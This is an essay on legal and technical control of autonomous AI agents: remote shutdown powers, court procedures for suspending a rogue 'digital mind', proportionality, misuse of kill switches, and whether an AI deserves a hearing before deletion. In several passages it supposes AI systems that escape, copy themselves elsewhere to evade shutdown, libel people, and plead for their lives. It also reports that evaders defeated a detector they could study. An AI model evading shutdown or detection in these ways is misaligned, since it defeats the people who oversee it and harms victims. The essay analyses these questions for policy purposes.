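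Similar bills have made less progress in other states. New Hampshire's House passed one in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). That bill based the right to compute on privacy as well as property and expression. A separate proposal to add such a right to the state's constitution failed in January, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. Ohio's bill left its House committee in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the House had not passed it by August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply a similar test to state agencies and local governments but not to the legislature. In South Carolina, a bill introduced in January was still in committee in March.

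Supporters argue that the government should have to justify a restriction, and that fraud and harassment remain illegal anyway. This requirement hardly hinders enforcement against ordinary offences, because an order against one named rental is about as narrow as a measure can be. It is a bigger obstacle to prevention, because a state that wanted identity checks in place before the first digital mind escaped would have to prove they were necessary while the danger was still hypothetical.

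### Who decides on a shutdown?

A company that thinks a regulation is unlawful can break it and argue its case when the government prosecutes. If the regulation is enforced through chips that stop working when they lose their licence, the company can argue its case only after the chips have stopped.

Hu and Rong nevertheless favour building rules into technical systems, because an AI agent with no reachable owner cannot be governed in any other way. In one of their examples, a draft Ethereum standard pays an agent for a job only after an evaluator approves the work. Without approval, the payment fails, so there is no violation to punish. Such a rule may keep operating when nobody with democratic authority supports it, so Hu and Rong set four conditions for *protocols*, the shared technical rules of a network. The conditions also suit a remote shutdown.

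| Condition | What it means | What a remote shutdown would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The power has a proper source of authority, such as an elected legislature | A statute that states who may order a shutdown and for which offences |
| Contestability | People can challenge, revise and override the rules | A prompt hearing, an appeal, and an expiry date for the power itself |
| Transparency | People can understand what the system does and which trade-offs its designers made | Published orders, reasons and error rates |
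| Non-domination | Nobody can use control of the system to exercise arbitrary power over others | Separate bodies to request, approve and carry out each order |

Several existing chokepoints do badly on the first condition. Nvidia is unelected, but it can decide which foreign cloud companies must install its tracking tool. Hu and Rong warn that those who control the technical chokepoints, including the makers of sealed processors, are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. A licensing scheme run from one country would have the same defect in every other country and would also reduce those countries' sovereignty.

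Transparency can also make detectors easier to evade. When Rahman and Tajdari let evaders study how their detector worked, some evaded it up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained it. An authority could reasonably keep a detector's code secret, as long as it published the error rates and let an independent expert examine the code for the court.

Contestability is the hardest to combine with speed. In the earlier takedown calculation, enforcers had ten days to stop the average copy, which is too short for a full hearing beforehand in most courts. A workable procedure would suspend first and hear the arguments soon afterwards:

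1. The victim or a prosecutor shows a judge evidence that connects an offence with a named rental.
2. The judge may order a suspension without hearing the other side. The operator has a day to save the program's memory and stop it.
3. The operator tells the customer, and anyone else it knows to depend on the program, how to object.
4. Within 14 days, the judge hears the operator, the customer, affected users and the victim. The suspension ends automatically unless the judge extends it.
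5. Either side can appeal, and the appeal court has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, in which to decide.

American federal courts already work roughly this way. A temporary restraining order that a judge issues without notice to the other side expires within 14 days, unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. In an emergency, an official might act before a judge could, but would then need a judge's approval within, say, 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies a slower route, since they would have to obey while they petitioned an appeals court.

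This procedure works only if the order is narrow. A judge can hear everyone with a stake in one rental, but not everyone who uses a cloud region or lives in a country. People affected by measures on that scale can have a say only in advance, when legislators decide what would justify such measures.

### Is a small offence worth an international crackdown?

Martin's objection to international crackdowns over minor offences is about *proportionality*. Under this principle, European courts consider whether a measure can achieve its purpose, whether a milder one would do, and whether its harm is excessive relative to its benefit.

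A crackdown over the $100 libel does badly on all three. It might not work, because copies could survive in a haven. Ending one rental would be much milder and would silence the digital mind at least for a while. The crackdown's harm could also far exceed its benefit. If it interrupted a network with 10,000 lawful customers for a day and cost each of them $20, they would lose $200,000 so that one person could collect $100.

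However, treating each offence separately understates the problem. If the same system libelled 5,000 people, the unpaid judgments would come to $500,000, and a measure that would be absurd for one victim might be reasonable for all of them. Courts already let people with small claims combine them in a class action. A judge deciding how far to go against a digital mind should be able to consider its whole record. Only proven offences should count, because otherwise an enforcer could justify almost any measure by collecting enough complaints.

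The victim could also be paid without any crackdown. In Britain, motor insurers finance a fund that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI systems would be cheap if the claims were small. If courts issued 10,000 uncollectable judgments of $100 a year, the fund would need $1 million a year, or 80 cents for each of the 1.25 million servers in the earlier registry example. This would not stop the libel or deter the digital mind, and server owners would pay for harm they had not caused. But the most expensive enforcement could then be reserved for harms that money cannot remedy.

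### A power over rivals and dissidents

Whoever can stop any AI system also has power over its users. A governing party could suspend the system that an opposition campaign uses to write to voters, or the one a newspaper uses to search leaked files. Egypt's government drew worldwide attention when it cut off the internet during mass protests against its rule. Suspending a single AI system would attract far less attention, and officials could call it a safety measure and say they were not free to explain it.

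Private parties could misuse the power too. People have sent websites false copyright notices to get criticism removed, and a company could likewise report a rival's agent just before a product launch. American courts discourage such misuse by normally requiring anyone who seeks a temporary restraining order to put up security, which covers the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Suspending an agent that earns $200 a week for two weeks would require about $400 in security. That is four times the damages in the libel case, so a court might have to waive the security for victims who could not afford it.

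The users of a suspended system may suffer most. Someone who is blind might depend on an AI system to read letters aloud, and a small business might keep all its bookkeeping in one. A week's warning would let them find a replacement, but it would also give the system time to copy itself elsewhere. The court could instead let users retrieve their files from the saved memory after the suspension, which would protect their records but not replace the service.

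A shutdown power can do harm even if nobody ever uses it. Hu and Rong take the idea of non-domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. An AI company that knew an official could switch off its models might stop criticising the government. No court could review this, because the official would not have issued an order.

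Dividing the power between several bodies makes such a threat less credible, since an official who needs a judge's signature cannot promise to carry it out. Engineers could also limit the power by keeping the authority's secret key in a device that signs at most 100 shutdown orders a day, each for one server. Switching off 1.25 million servers would then take 34 years. Responding to a catastrophe would require a separate key without this limit, which could be used only if several bodies agreed. The main remaining danger would be that they declare a catastrophe too readily.

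### Should the AI system get a hearing?

If a digital mind's interests matter morally, permanently deleting it might resemble an execution. Nobody can reliably tell whether those interests matter, and a court cannot reverse a deletion. Even someone who thinks the chance is small could accept storing the mind instead, because storage is cheap. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 500 GB of weights costs $10 a month. If the weights are public, the operator has to save only the instructions, memories and private key, which might cost a few cents.

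Saving the memory also makes a hearing possible. A suspended program cannot answer questions, but a court could run it on a machine with no network connection and appoint a lawyer to represent it, as courts do for young children. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the United States Supreme Court weighed three things to decide how much procedure the government owes a person: the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The risk of a mistake would be high for a digital mind with a thousand copies, which is a good reason to hold a hearing before deletion. The case for a hearing before a short suspension is weaker, because the court can undo the suspension.

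An indefinite suspension may be little better than deletion if nobody ever has a reason to restart the digital mind, so a court would have to review it from time to time. The hearing would also create a privacy problem, because the digital mind's memory might contain years of conversations with people unconnected to the case. If the digital mind has moral status, reading all of its memory would intrude on its privacy too. The judge could limit the search to entries about the offence.

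A sceptic would reply that these precautions wrongly treat a program as a person. A language model has learned from human writing how people beg for their lives, so its pleas are poor evidence that it has anything to lose. The American guarantee of due process protects only persons, and AI systems are not legally persons. Hearings would also be easy to exploit. A digital mind with 1,000 copies could demand 1,000 hearings, which would occupy a judge for 25 weeks at an hour each. Keeping a saved copy is also risky, because somebody might steal it and restart it.

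The sceptic is right that courts cannot give every copy its own hearing before acting, but they could suspend all the copies that share a wallet or a goal and then hear them together. The objection to saving the memory is much weaker, because human interests justify saving it even if the digital mind has no interests of its own. The memory may be the only evidence of who gave the system its instructions, and it may hold the key to the money that would pay the victim. A court that had stopped the wrong program would also need the memory to correct the mistake. The digital mind's moral status becomes decisive only later, when no human needs the memory any more and someone asks permission to erase it.
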